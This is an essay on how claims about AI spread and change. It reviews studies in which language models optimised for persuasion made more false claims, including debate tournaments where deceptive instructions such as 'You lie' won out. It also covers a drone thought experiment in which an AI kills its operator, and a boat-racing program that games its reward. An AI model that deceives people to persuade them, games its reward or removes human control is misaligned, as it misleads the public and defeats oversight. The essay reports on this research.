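The best-known evidence that false claims spread better comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*. They collected about 126,000 cascades that about three million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets that starts from one tweet. Six fact-checking organisations had rated the stories and agreed with one another in 95 to 98% of cases. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. A true story took about six times as long as a false one to reach 1,500 people.

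People who spread false stories had fewer followers and were less active, so their popularity can't explain the difference. Automated accounts can't explain it either, because they spread true and false stories about equally. False stories were 70% more likely than true ones to be retweeted, after adjusting for the features of the account that posted first. Vosoughi and colleagues suspect that novelty is part of the reason. They compared each story with tweets the user had seen in the previous sixty days, and the false ones differed more from those tweets. Replies to false stories also contained more words expressing surprise and disgust.

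The 70% advantage that false stories have in retweeting may be enough to explain why they spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. Suppose that each person who shares a true story brings in 0.5 further sharers on average, and each person who shares a false one brings in 0.85. The average true cascade then contains 2 people and the average false one 6.7. At the tenth link there will be about one person for every thousand true cascades and one for every five false cascades, a two-hundredfold difference that comes from the same 70% advantage compounding at each link. To show that false stories also spread in a different pattern, researchers would have to compare true and false cascades of the same size.

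Fact-checkers look into stories that somebody doubts, so they may have missed many dull true ones. To test for this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students investigate 13,240 cascades that none of the fact-checking organisations had examined. The students agreed on the verdict for 90% of them, and the false ones again spread farther than the true ones.

Each cascade also reaches only part of a story's audience. True stories were more likely than false ones to start over 1,000 separate cascades, because many people posted them independently. A story with 5,000 separate posts, each retweeted twice, has more sharers than one that spreads to 10,000 people from a single post. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that the true ones got more shares each. Vosoughi and colleagues reply that the Facebook study was smaller and missed the rise of false news after 2013. Those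 are fair points, but they don't settle whether people share more falsehood than truth in total.

*Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* examined 60 million tweets by people interested in French politics around the 2017 presidential election. It found 4,888 links to stories that the newspaper *Le Monde* had marked as fake, or about one tweet in 12,000. Fake stories averaged nearly four times as many shares as debunkings (27.3 versus 7.12), but very few people shared either. The count may have missed debunkings in other newspapers.

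None of these studies measured belief. People retweet things to mock them, to warn their friends or to ask whether they are true, and some of the disgusted replies may have come from people who didn't believe what they were replying to. An article on conspiracy theories, *Repeating is not believing*, draws this distinction in its title. Headlines also differ from arguments because they have no premises to examine, and people who share them don't have to defend them.

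### Bad news and disgusting stories

Alarming or unpleasant material tends to attract readers and spread whether or not it is true. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) analysed headlines from Upworthy, a pioneer of click-bait, and found that negative words made people more likely to read a story. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found a similar effect on sharing. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* found that false rumours on Twitter contained more words of disgust, fear and surprise than true ones, and that their cascades lasted about 150 hours on average, compared with 72 for true rumours.

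If an editor tries two headlines on the same story, any difference in clicks is due to the wording, since the facts are the same. Headline tests are therefore a good way to measure content bias, but they don't measure persuasion well, because a reader can click on a frightening headline and find the article unconvincing.

The preference for negative content isn't universal either. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* describes earlier research as divided. Bad events hold attention and stay in memory better than good ones, and people who follow politics tend to pick negative and cynical stories. But people also use more positive than negative language across many kinds of text, and on Twitter they mostly post about happy things.

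In Eriksson and Coultas's experiment, people were more likely to choose to read, remember and pass on the more disgusting versions of a story. Claidière, Mercier and a third researcher ran a similar experiment with stories about bloodletting, or draining blood to treat illness. People remembered a story better if the healer cut the part of the body that hurt, and versions in which he cut somewhere else drifted towards that one. For most illnesses, bloodletting did nothing or made the patient worse. The same habit of rebuilding what they heard led people to repair the argument about Linda, but here it made the case for a bad treatment more persuasive. People retelling the stories could judge which version felt natural, but they could not learn from the story whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

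### How much checking truth needs

The results fit together if true answers spread better when hearers can easily check them and have a reason to. The share of hearers who must check depends on how much more appealing the false version is. Suppose that people who don't check retell a false version *a* times as often as a true one, and that a fraction *c* of hearers check and never repeat what they find to be false. The true version gains on the false one when *a* × (1 − *c*) is less than 1, that is, when *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*a*.

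The 70% advantage on Twitter makes *a* 1.7, so 41% of hearers would have to catch the falsehood before passing it on. The ratio from the French election gives about 74%. Users were presumably already doing some checking, so these shares would be in addition to that. The formula also assumes that nobody mistakes a true story for a false one, and such mistakes would raise the required shares further.

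In the Lyon classrooms nearly everybody who heard the right answer could check it. Adding five cents to $1.05 takes a few seconds, and everyone accepts the rules of addition. The news stories were harder to check, but the three students mostly settled them with simple web searches. Twitter's users could have done the same, but retweeting takes one tap and nobody asks for a reason. In the classroom, each student's neighbours disagreed and wanted to know why. Mercier and Sperber would predict this difference, because on their theory people examine claims most closely when somebody else is trying to change their minds.

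Checking also depends on agreeing what would count as a check. Alexander, a psychiatrist, gives the example of a patient who believes that everyone hates her. She and her therapist may agree that she will ask her boyfriend that evening whether he does, and write down beforehand what she expects him to say. Alexander also praises four political scientists who had reached opposite conclusions about whether corrections backfire. They designed a larger study together, checked the results independently, and found that corrections mostly didn't backfire. In both cases, the two sides accept the test before they know the result, so neither can easily dismiss it afterwards.

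### How far AI arguments pass the test

Some arguments in the AI debate are nearly as easy to check as the answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Someone who hears a list of technologies that people wrongly feared can ask whether any feared technology turned out badly, and will probably think of one within a minute. Grace's version of the AI risk argument, which replaces AI with corporations, lets readers test the form of the reasoning against a familiar case. Neither check requires trusting anybody, so a good objection should spread among people who talk it through.

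Nobody, however, can look up what goals a superhuman machine would have, or whether people would notice the danger in time. The two sides also disagree about premises, such as whether any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so they lack the common ground that let people settle the Linda puzzle. Fear, novelty and relief therefore have much more influence on what people repeat about these questions.

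If the case for AI risk were demonstrable in the way the puzzles are, the people who understand it would probably have convinced the rest by now. Yudkowsky has been making it for many years, but Field's survey found that safety researchers and people in industry still disagreed widely. The sceptics' case has the same problem, since they haven't produced a refutation that believers accept. But the least worried experts in that survey were also the least familiar with AI safety, so many of them may never have discussed the subject with somebody who disagreed, and Alexander would say that nobody has tried debate yet. Grace's list of gaps is some evidence against that explanation, since those gaps remained after her many conversations with people who worry about AI.

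Long discussion can also end in agreement when nobody knows the answer, as it did in the Lyon group that got every answer wrong. Somebody could have shown that group the solution to its puzzle the next day. But a community that loses its doubters at every step, and whose question can't yet be answered, could agree just as completely for years.

Most of the public will not work through the arguments and will have to rely on experts. If the experiments on trust are a guide, people who hear that a famous scientist is worried may come to share the worry but will be bad at passing on the reason for it. The next listener hears only the conclusion, or a reason the last speaker made up. The same goes for people reassured by a famous scientist who isn't worried.

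Several researchers have used language models to test whether debate helps a judge who can't check the answer herself. People who disagree about AI could also agree in advance, as the four political scientists did, on an observation that would change their minds. That is feasible for claims about how existing systems behave, and some events already provide evidence about them. It would be much harder for the claim that nobody could stop a hostile superintelligence, because the only direct test would be to build one.

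## Experiments that select language-model text for persuasiveness

People who study how an argument changed over time usually have few of the versions that didn't survive. Researchers who use a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to write more of it, can keep those versions too. They can generate many versions of a message, train the model on the ones an audience prefers, and count the false statements before and after. Unlike selection that happens without anyone directing it, this selection is deliberate, because the researchers make audience preference the only criterion. Their experiments can measure how accuracy changes when persuasiveness decides which versions survive, but not how strongly a real public favours persuasive arguments.

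### Rewarding whatever an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages, and twenty simulated customers, voters or users read two of them and each chose one. GPT-4o-mini simulated all twenty, using a different written biography for each. El and Zou discarded the less popular message and trained the model to write more like the other. In a variation called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the reasons the audience gave.

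On new items, the trained models usually beat the untrained ones, but only modestly. After text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons and Llama's sales pitches won 55.9%, but Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.5%. El and Zou then used a larger model, GPT-4o, to look for five kinds of content they considered harmful. The table gives the share of messages containing each kind, before training and after text feedback.

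| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| False claims in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

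Nine of the ten shares rose, most of them only slightly, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. El and Zou summarize the sales results as a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is Llama's after text feedback, and equals about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false claims rose from about 17 to about 49 in 1,024.

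The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, income, education and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, but without a biography. Harmful content fell in 7 of 20 comparisons with this audience and in 2 of 20 with the first. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased in every comparison with both audiences.

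Populist rhetoric need not be false, but it shows the same drift towards vividness as the car argument. One model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution" before training, and afterwards described the candidate as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Another trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't have noticed. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise inventions like this.

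They also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is close to the simulated audience's 55.9%, but the real people also had no product to look at.

### Persuading people with more claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100 before and after the conversation. A model with access to web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

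The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

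People responded to evidence more than to rhetoric, but this is less encouraging for truth than it looks, because the models' evidence became less accurate as they supplied more of it. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

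The method in this study that came closest to selection had the model produce at least twelve possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose the reply it rated most persuasive. Among the open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but had no measurable effect on persuasion. One person's change of opinion may be too noisy to show which conversations were worth imitating.

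The false claims probably did little to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no sign that false claims added to persuasion once they allowed for the total number of claims. Models persuaded people by making more claims, and the ones that made the most got more of them wrong.

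The more accurate conversations also made fewer claims, much as the sounder arguments in the car example were duller. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. So the listener heard about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, and about 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9.

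A model could also mislead people using only accurate claims, since it had to defend whichever position the researchers gave it. The effects could be much smaller in ordinary life, because the participants were paid to complete a set task, and few people may otherwise choose to spend nine minutes in dense political argument with a chatbot.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to replies of human length at human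 speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Longer replies are also harder to check. A listener who could look up the one doubtful claim in a 54-word reply probably couldn't look up every doubtful claim in a reply five times as long.

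*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that persuasive text need not be less accurate, as it was in *Moloch's Bargain* and the 2025 conversations. The paper used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. When the reward depended only on the change in the listener's beliefs, misaligned behaviour increased substantially, because such a reward doesn't distinguish a good reason from a fabricated one. But persuasion and alignment could both improve when the model was given explicit guidance on strategy, training started from a stronger model, and the reward depended on how the model persuaded people. Nobody sets such a reward when people retell arguments to each other, though listeners who object to bad reasons do something similar.

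### Adding an opponent

Nobody argued the other side in any of these experiments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested whether an opponent makes a difference, using models such as GPT-4-Turbo. They took questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two copies of a model, both with access to the story, argued for different answers over three rounds, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose one. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. The researchers told the judge to trust only the marked quotations.

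For comparison, the researchers also tested "consultancy". A single model argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, and the judge could question the model. "No help" in the table means that the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judge's source of help | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
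| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

They then made the debaters and consultants more persuasive by selection. A model wrote up to sixteen versions of an argument, and another model, which hadn't read the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Model judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive this way, and less often as consultants did.

Both debaters had improved, but the one defending the right answer gained more. Consultants gained more when they defended the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful and honest had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones, perhaps by finding deceptive approaches.

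The researchers also read the transcripts of the cases that human judges got wrong. In consultancy, the most common reason was that the judge had failed to get the crucial quotations out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. An opposing debater, having read the story, would have known what the consultant left out and had every reason to quote it. Letting judges question the debaters didn't improve the judges' accuracy.

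Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran the experiment closest to cultural selection. They started with 35 short instructions for debaters, grouped into seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The deception instructions included "You lie" and "You invent data". Debaters using the instructions competed over the same kind of questions as Khan's. For 20 generations, the researchers ran a tournament, dropped the worse half of each family and had a model write new variants of the rest.

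In one version, an instruction's score depended on how often debaters using it convinced the judge, whether or not they were right. In the other, two instructions worked as a team and were scored on how often the judge reached the right answer. Reedi and colleagues report that in 10 of 12 conditions, the judge's accuracy fell less between the questions used for selection and new ones when instructions had been selected for persuasion.

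This result supports selection for persuasion less than it seems to. That method never used the right answers, so it couldn't tailor the instructions to them, and one would expect similar accuracy on the questions used for selection and on new ones. The largest difference between the two methods, 13.9 points, came from the condition with three questions for selection and three for testing. With a hundred of each, the methods were within about three points of each other, and selection for truth did better with one of the three models. The more useful result is that instructions selected for persuasion often matched or beat those selected for truth in accuracy on new questions.

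In the run that Reedi and colleagues describe most fully, the rational instructions were ahead for most of the 20 generations, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. By then, short instructions such as "You lie" had given way to long ones that told the debater to pose as the leading authority and stress that experts overwhelmingly agreed. The judge couldn't check these claims, because the debates had no verified quotations like those in Khan's experiment. That may be why deception did so well, but nobody has compared debates with and without them. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone, since it can reward deception.

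So an opponent helps most when both sides have the relevant facts and the judge can verify their quotes. Critics and supporters of AI risk arguments do oppose each other, but on the disputed steps neither side has a source text, such as a story, to quote from.

### Models as carriers of ideas

In the rationality family, the instructions also grew from about 10 words to more than 200, although nobody had asked for longer ones. Longer instructions may have worked better, but Reedi and colleagues give two other possible reasons. Models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, which would be a form of selection. Earlier experiments also found that when models rewrite a text over many generations, its length tends to drift towards a particular value, which would be a form of transformation. Both effects could influence any argument that passes through many language models before reaching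 a reader.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit describes two opposite pressures on the characters that chatbots play. Where nobody moderates them, characters last if they get people to give them time, money or protection, often by claiming to be conscious or by forming emotional bonds. Companies push towards characters that seem harmless, deny being conscious and appear content to serve. Kulveit thinks the typical assistant falls in between and spreads a mild form of successionism, with talk of partnership and cosmic evolution instead of replacement.

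He has since made a broader claim, that ideas able to spread through AI can now persist even if they destroy the people who believe them. His example is a prophecy from 1856, when a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa named Nongqawuse had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved within a year or so. The prophecy disappeared along with the community that had believed it.

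Kulveit compares this with disease. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly, so very deadly viruses tend to die out or become milder. This limit doesn't apply when a virus lives mainly in one species and only sometimes infects another, because deaths in the second species do little to stop it spreading. If ideas spread mainly between AI systems, people would be like the second species. Kulveit doesn't expect mass suicide. He thinks ideas are more likely to succeed if they persuade people to spend their resources on helping AI spread them.

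His example of ideas circulating through AI is from 2024, when Google's AI told people to put glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, apparently because of an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing her article as a source for the right amount of glue.

Readers raised several objections. One pointed out that there are more than nine million Xhosa today, so perhaps the belief died out because everyone could see that it had failed. People could learn from such a failure just as well if the idea had come from a machine. Another reader noted that such learning protects people only from ideas whose harm they can see in others, not from ideas that would harm everybody at once or much later, such as successionism. The mother who shortened the manioc recipe had the same problem.

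Others thought Kulveit had shown only that a restraint on harmful ideas might disappear. Even if harming people no longer held an idea back, it wouldn't necessarily help the idea spread, and most ideas that do well among AI systems might neither help nor harm people. They might also be too strange to appeal to anyone. *Moloch's Bargain* offers a little evidence against that last point, since real buyers preferred the same pitches as a simulated audience, by almost the same margin, but that result came from one model and one kind of text.

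One reader distinguished the spread of ideas among AI systems from their spread from AI systems to people. The conversation experiments are relevant to the spread to people, and show that current models can change people's opinions at least for a while. None of the experiments tested the spread among AI systems, because in each the researchers decided what counted as success. Testing it would require letting models exchange arguments for many rounds without rewarding anything, then seeing which versions became common and how those affected people.

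A further objection was that people will still own most of the wealth and will choose AI systems that are good for them, so ideas that hurt people will lose customers. A reply in the same discussion was that wealth gives people little protection from ideas that change what they want to buy. It cited the philosopher Will MacAskill, who has persuaded many people to give away money and change careers for unselfish causes without superhuman powers of persuasion.

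## What happened to particular AI arguments as they were repeated

Outside the laboratory, a few AI arguments survive in enough written versions to show where the wording changed. People worried about AI risk have used the paperclip maximiser, a story about tanks and a report about a drone. Sceptics have used a comparison with Mars, a statistic about company AI projects and a paper by Apple. Some of these changed through selection and some through transformation. Error also played a part, when one person got a fact wrong and others repeated the mistake accurately.

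### A question and a thought experiment that became events

Lecturers have told students for decades about a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which the US Army trained to spot tanks in photographs. In the story, the network worked perfectly until the Army tried new photographs, and then it did no better than chance. The photographer had taken all the pictures of tanks on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky told this story in 2008 to warn that a machine may learn something different from what its makers meant to teach it, but added that he had never found an original source.

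Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, also failed to find a source for the tank story after years of looking. The versions he collected differ in nearly every detail.

| Version | What the network was supposed to tell apart | What it had learned to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Woods with and without half-hidden tanks | Woods with and without shadows |
| 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Sharp photographs and fuzzy ones |
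| 2006 | Real tanks and plywood cut-outs | Clear skies and cloudy ones |
| 2011 | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Two ways of developing film |
| 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | Morning and afternoon |
| 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Sunny days and cloudy ones |

The story probably began as a question. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky that about half a century earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks, and had suggested at the end that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Gwern thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and a colleague. Their method appears to have removed differences in overall brightness, so Fredkin was probably wrong. But the Army liked the results enough to classify them, and nobody published an answer to his question.

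Somebody then turned the suggestion into a discovery. Listeners want to know how the researchers found out, so tellers supplied different endings: a suspicious Pentagon, an embarrassing demonstration to the military, robot tanks firing wildly on hazy days. This is transformation towards a complete story with a punchline. Selection probably helped too, because later writers relied on the version told in 1992 by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI. He and his brother called the story a "legend" in an article, but the word is missing from his book of the same year.

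Many people who told the story said it might be untrue, including one who wrote in 1998 that this "doesn't really matter". Gwern thinks it does matter, because real cases would teach students more. For instance, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich found that a program he had trained to recognise insects was responding to bubbles in the alcohol around them. Gwern also fears that an imaginary mistake that anyone could spot makes AI look like a toy, which would undermine the warning the story is meant to illustrate. His account of the story's origin is partly guesswork, though, and one person remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

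At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a hypothetical test as though the Air Force had run it. In his account, a simulated drone had to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it instead destroyed the communication tower the operator was using. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes him saying "We trained the system".

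On 2 June the Society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* reproduces the notice. By the time the notice appeared, the story had spread widely. The blog Jabberwocking had concluded that a single misplaced priority in the code can set an AI running wild, and had to add the correction underneath. PolitiFact checked a version circulating on Instagram. Vice rewrote its article, but the page's address still describes a drone that kills its operator.

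The drone story was plainly an error, and it was corrected within days. Reporters could check it with the speaker and with an organisation that knew whether the test had happened, but nobody has ever had such sources for the tank story. It is unknown how many people who saw the drone story also saw the correction.

### Two meanings of the paperclip maximiser

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined superintelligence that turns the Earth, and then as much of space as it can reach, into paperclips. *Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Venkat Arun, gives the usual version, in which somebody tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes resources and resists being switched off because that helps it make more.

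The popular version of the paperclip maximizer argument is about outer alignment failure, in which people give a machine the wrong goal. According to *Squiggle Maximizer*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, Yudkowsky has said he intended a lesson about inner alignment failure, in which people try to give a machine a sensible goal but training gives it a different one. In his version, that goal is to make tiny molecular shapes that look like paperclips.

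In the popular version of the argument, the danger is a careless order, so a sceptic can answer that people would word the order better or that a clever machine would understand what they meant. Neither answer works if the machine understands perfectly but has a different goal. The popular version is easier to picture but also easier to refute, so someone who has heard only that version may think the whole argument is weak.

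The popular meaning of the paperclip example, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing a machine's goals, is about as old as the example itself. Yudkowsky mentioned a hostile AI making "an infinite number of paperclips" on a mailing list in March 2003, without explaining how it came to have that goal. That summer, Nick Bostrom published a paper in which such a mistake leads a machine to start turning the planet into paperclip factories. The record therefore doesn't show that the public corrupted Yudkowsky's idea. Yudkowsky remembers an earlier message that used the example with the meaning he intended, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, apparently without success.

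On this evidence, two meanings were available early on and people mostly repeated one of them, which is selection. There was also some transformation, since Bostrom described a mistake in designing a goal system, and retellings have reduced it to a one-line order. The correction hasn't replaced the popular version, which Arun still tells. LessWrong renamed its entry, but the entry still refers to paperclips after its historical note. The popular version may have lasted because a paperclip is easier to picture than a squiggle maximiser.

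### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an interviewer in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* prints his full answer. In it, he said that Mars might one day be overpopulated and polluted, with people dying there, and that this would then be a pressing problem, but that it wasn't productive to work on it now. He said evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know.

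At a conference in March 2016, Ng's line was now "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He still admitted that intelligent robots were possible some day, but no longer as part of the line. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, a Quora answer, he added that people hadn't even landed on the planet yet. According to the quotation site Quotewise, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, repeated the line without the word "today". Tegmark worries about AI risk, and he called the line eloquent, so Ng's opponents may have helped to spread it.

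Ng did most of the shortening himself, so this is a case of transformation by the author followed by selection of the shortest form. The shortening also changed the argument. The 2015 answer rests on a forecast that dangerous AI is centuries away and a claim that early work would achieve nothing, both of which a listener can dispute. The short version replaces the forecast with the image of an empty planet, and a listener who laughs has accepted the forecast without noticing that it was a premise.

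A participant in the 2015 forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") pointed out that working on Martian overpopulation would be absurd, so Ng seemed to be calling the worry about AI ridiculous, not just premature. His line contained no false statement to retract, and people kept quoting it. Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, criticized him for it after seven more years of AI research.

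### The 95% of AI pilots that failed

In July 2025, NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that designs ways for AI agents to work together, published a report on how companies were using AI. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report's central claim that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value", while most have no measurable effect on profit and loss. An early Fortune article (2025) instead described the successful 5% as achieving rapid revenue growth. Within days, headlines said that 95% of AI pilots fail.

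Few people would call a pilot that saves a company £200,000 a year a failure, even though it is not extracting millions. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes at length the business professor Kevin Werbach, who read the MIT NANDA report several times and couldn't find where the 95% came from. The closest figure was 5% for custom-built tools that companies had successfully put into use, with success defined as a marked and sustained gain in productivity or profit.

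Even that figure is ambiguous. Raynovich reads the report's chart as showing that about 20% of companies had piloted a tool for a specific task and 5% had succeeded with one, but the report doesn't explain what the 5% is a share of. If it is a share of all the companies, 75% of the pilots failed. The chart put successful use of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, at 40%. Accounts of the sample also differ, with Fortune counting 150 interviews and Raynovich 52. Raynovich's firm sells access to a database of AI projects that he admits favours successes, but anybody with the report can check what he says about the chart.

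The headline came partly from error, since the report didn't show how it reached the 95% figure, and partly from transformation, as "no measurable effect on profit" became "fail" and "custom tools" became "AI". Selection best explains why this number spread when others didn't. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, points out that a consulting firm had reported in 2023 that 88% of pilots never reached production, and share prices hadn't moved. In August 2025 investors were already nervous about an AI bubble and, in his view, looking for reasons to sell. Technology shares fell sharply that week.

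The report mostly blamed the companies, which didn't know how to use AI, and not the models, so it didn't support the conclusion investors drew about the technology. Kahn also notes that NANDA could benefit if people believed that current methods fail and its own would work better, though he found no sign that it had skewed anything. Corrections appeared quickly but reached far fewer people. Raynovich complained that Werbach's criticism was buried under dozens of reposts of the headline.

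Kahn and Raynovich treat the figure as a claim about business. Anyone using it to dismiss AI risk would also have to argue that machines that don't raise profits now won't become dangerous later, and neither of them argues this.

### Apple's puzzles and a joke that people believed

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used puzzles to test reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. According to The Decoder, the researchers argued that the models match patterns and lack true general reasoning. VentureBeat quotes a software entrepreneur who announced that Apple had "just proved" that such models don't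 reason at all. He was generalizing from the paper's reported failures on a few kinds of puzzle to everything the models do.

Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied with a joke paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen noted that it deserved to be first author. 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025) reported the paper as a detailed rebuttal. A later paper, whose title added a third "Illusion", called it "a compelling critique", according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025). In an explanation reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen said he had thought the satire was obvious until a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive submissions of about that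 quality.

People copied Lawsen's text accurately but mistook his joke for a serious paper, and little in the copies would have corrected them because the paper looks like any other. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Gary Marcus complained that people were still circulating it as real after Lawsen had admitted it was a joke. Marcus is a long-standing critic of language models who thinks Apple was basically right, so he had reason to enjoy the episode. But his complaint suggests that the correction was slow to reach people who liked the conclusion.

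The joke also contained a good point. Another of Apple's puzzles asks the solver to ferry people across a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving those cases. Readers who checked that point and accepted it were right to do so, whether or not Lawsen was serious.

Marcus took Apple's results as a reason to doubt that language models alone could ever reach human-level general intelligence. He didn't claim that AI is safe, and the coverage of the paper and the joke was about whether models can reason.

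### Stories that came through unchanged

These six cases can't show how often AI arguments get distorted. Gwern looked into the tank story because nobody could find its source, and fact-checkers looked into the drone story because it sounded like a film. People have little reason to investigate a story that is repeated correctly, and confirming one attracts little attention. To estimate how common distortion is, somebody would have to list the anecdotes in, say, ten textbooks before knowing anything about their history, then trace every one.

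At least one good story has stayed accurate in the retelling. OpenAI rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game, and the program never finished the race because it scored more by circling and hitting the same targets again. Gwern retells this in one line that keeps the essentials and cites OpenAI's own account. The story is as funny as the tank story and makes a similar point about machines that do what their makers rewarded instead of what their makers wanted.

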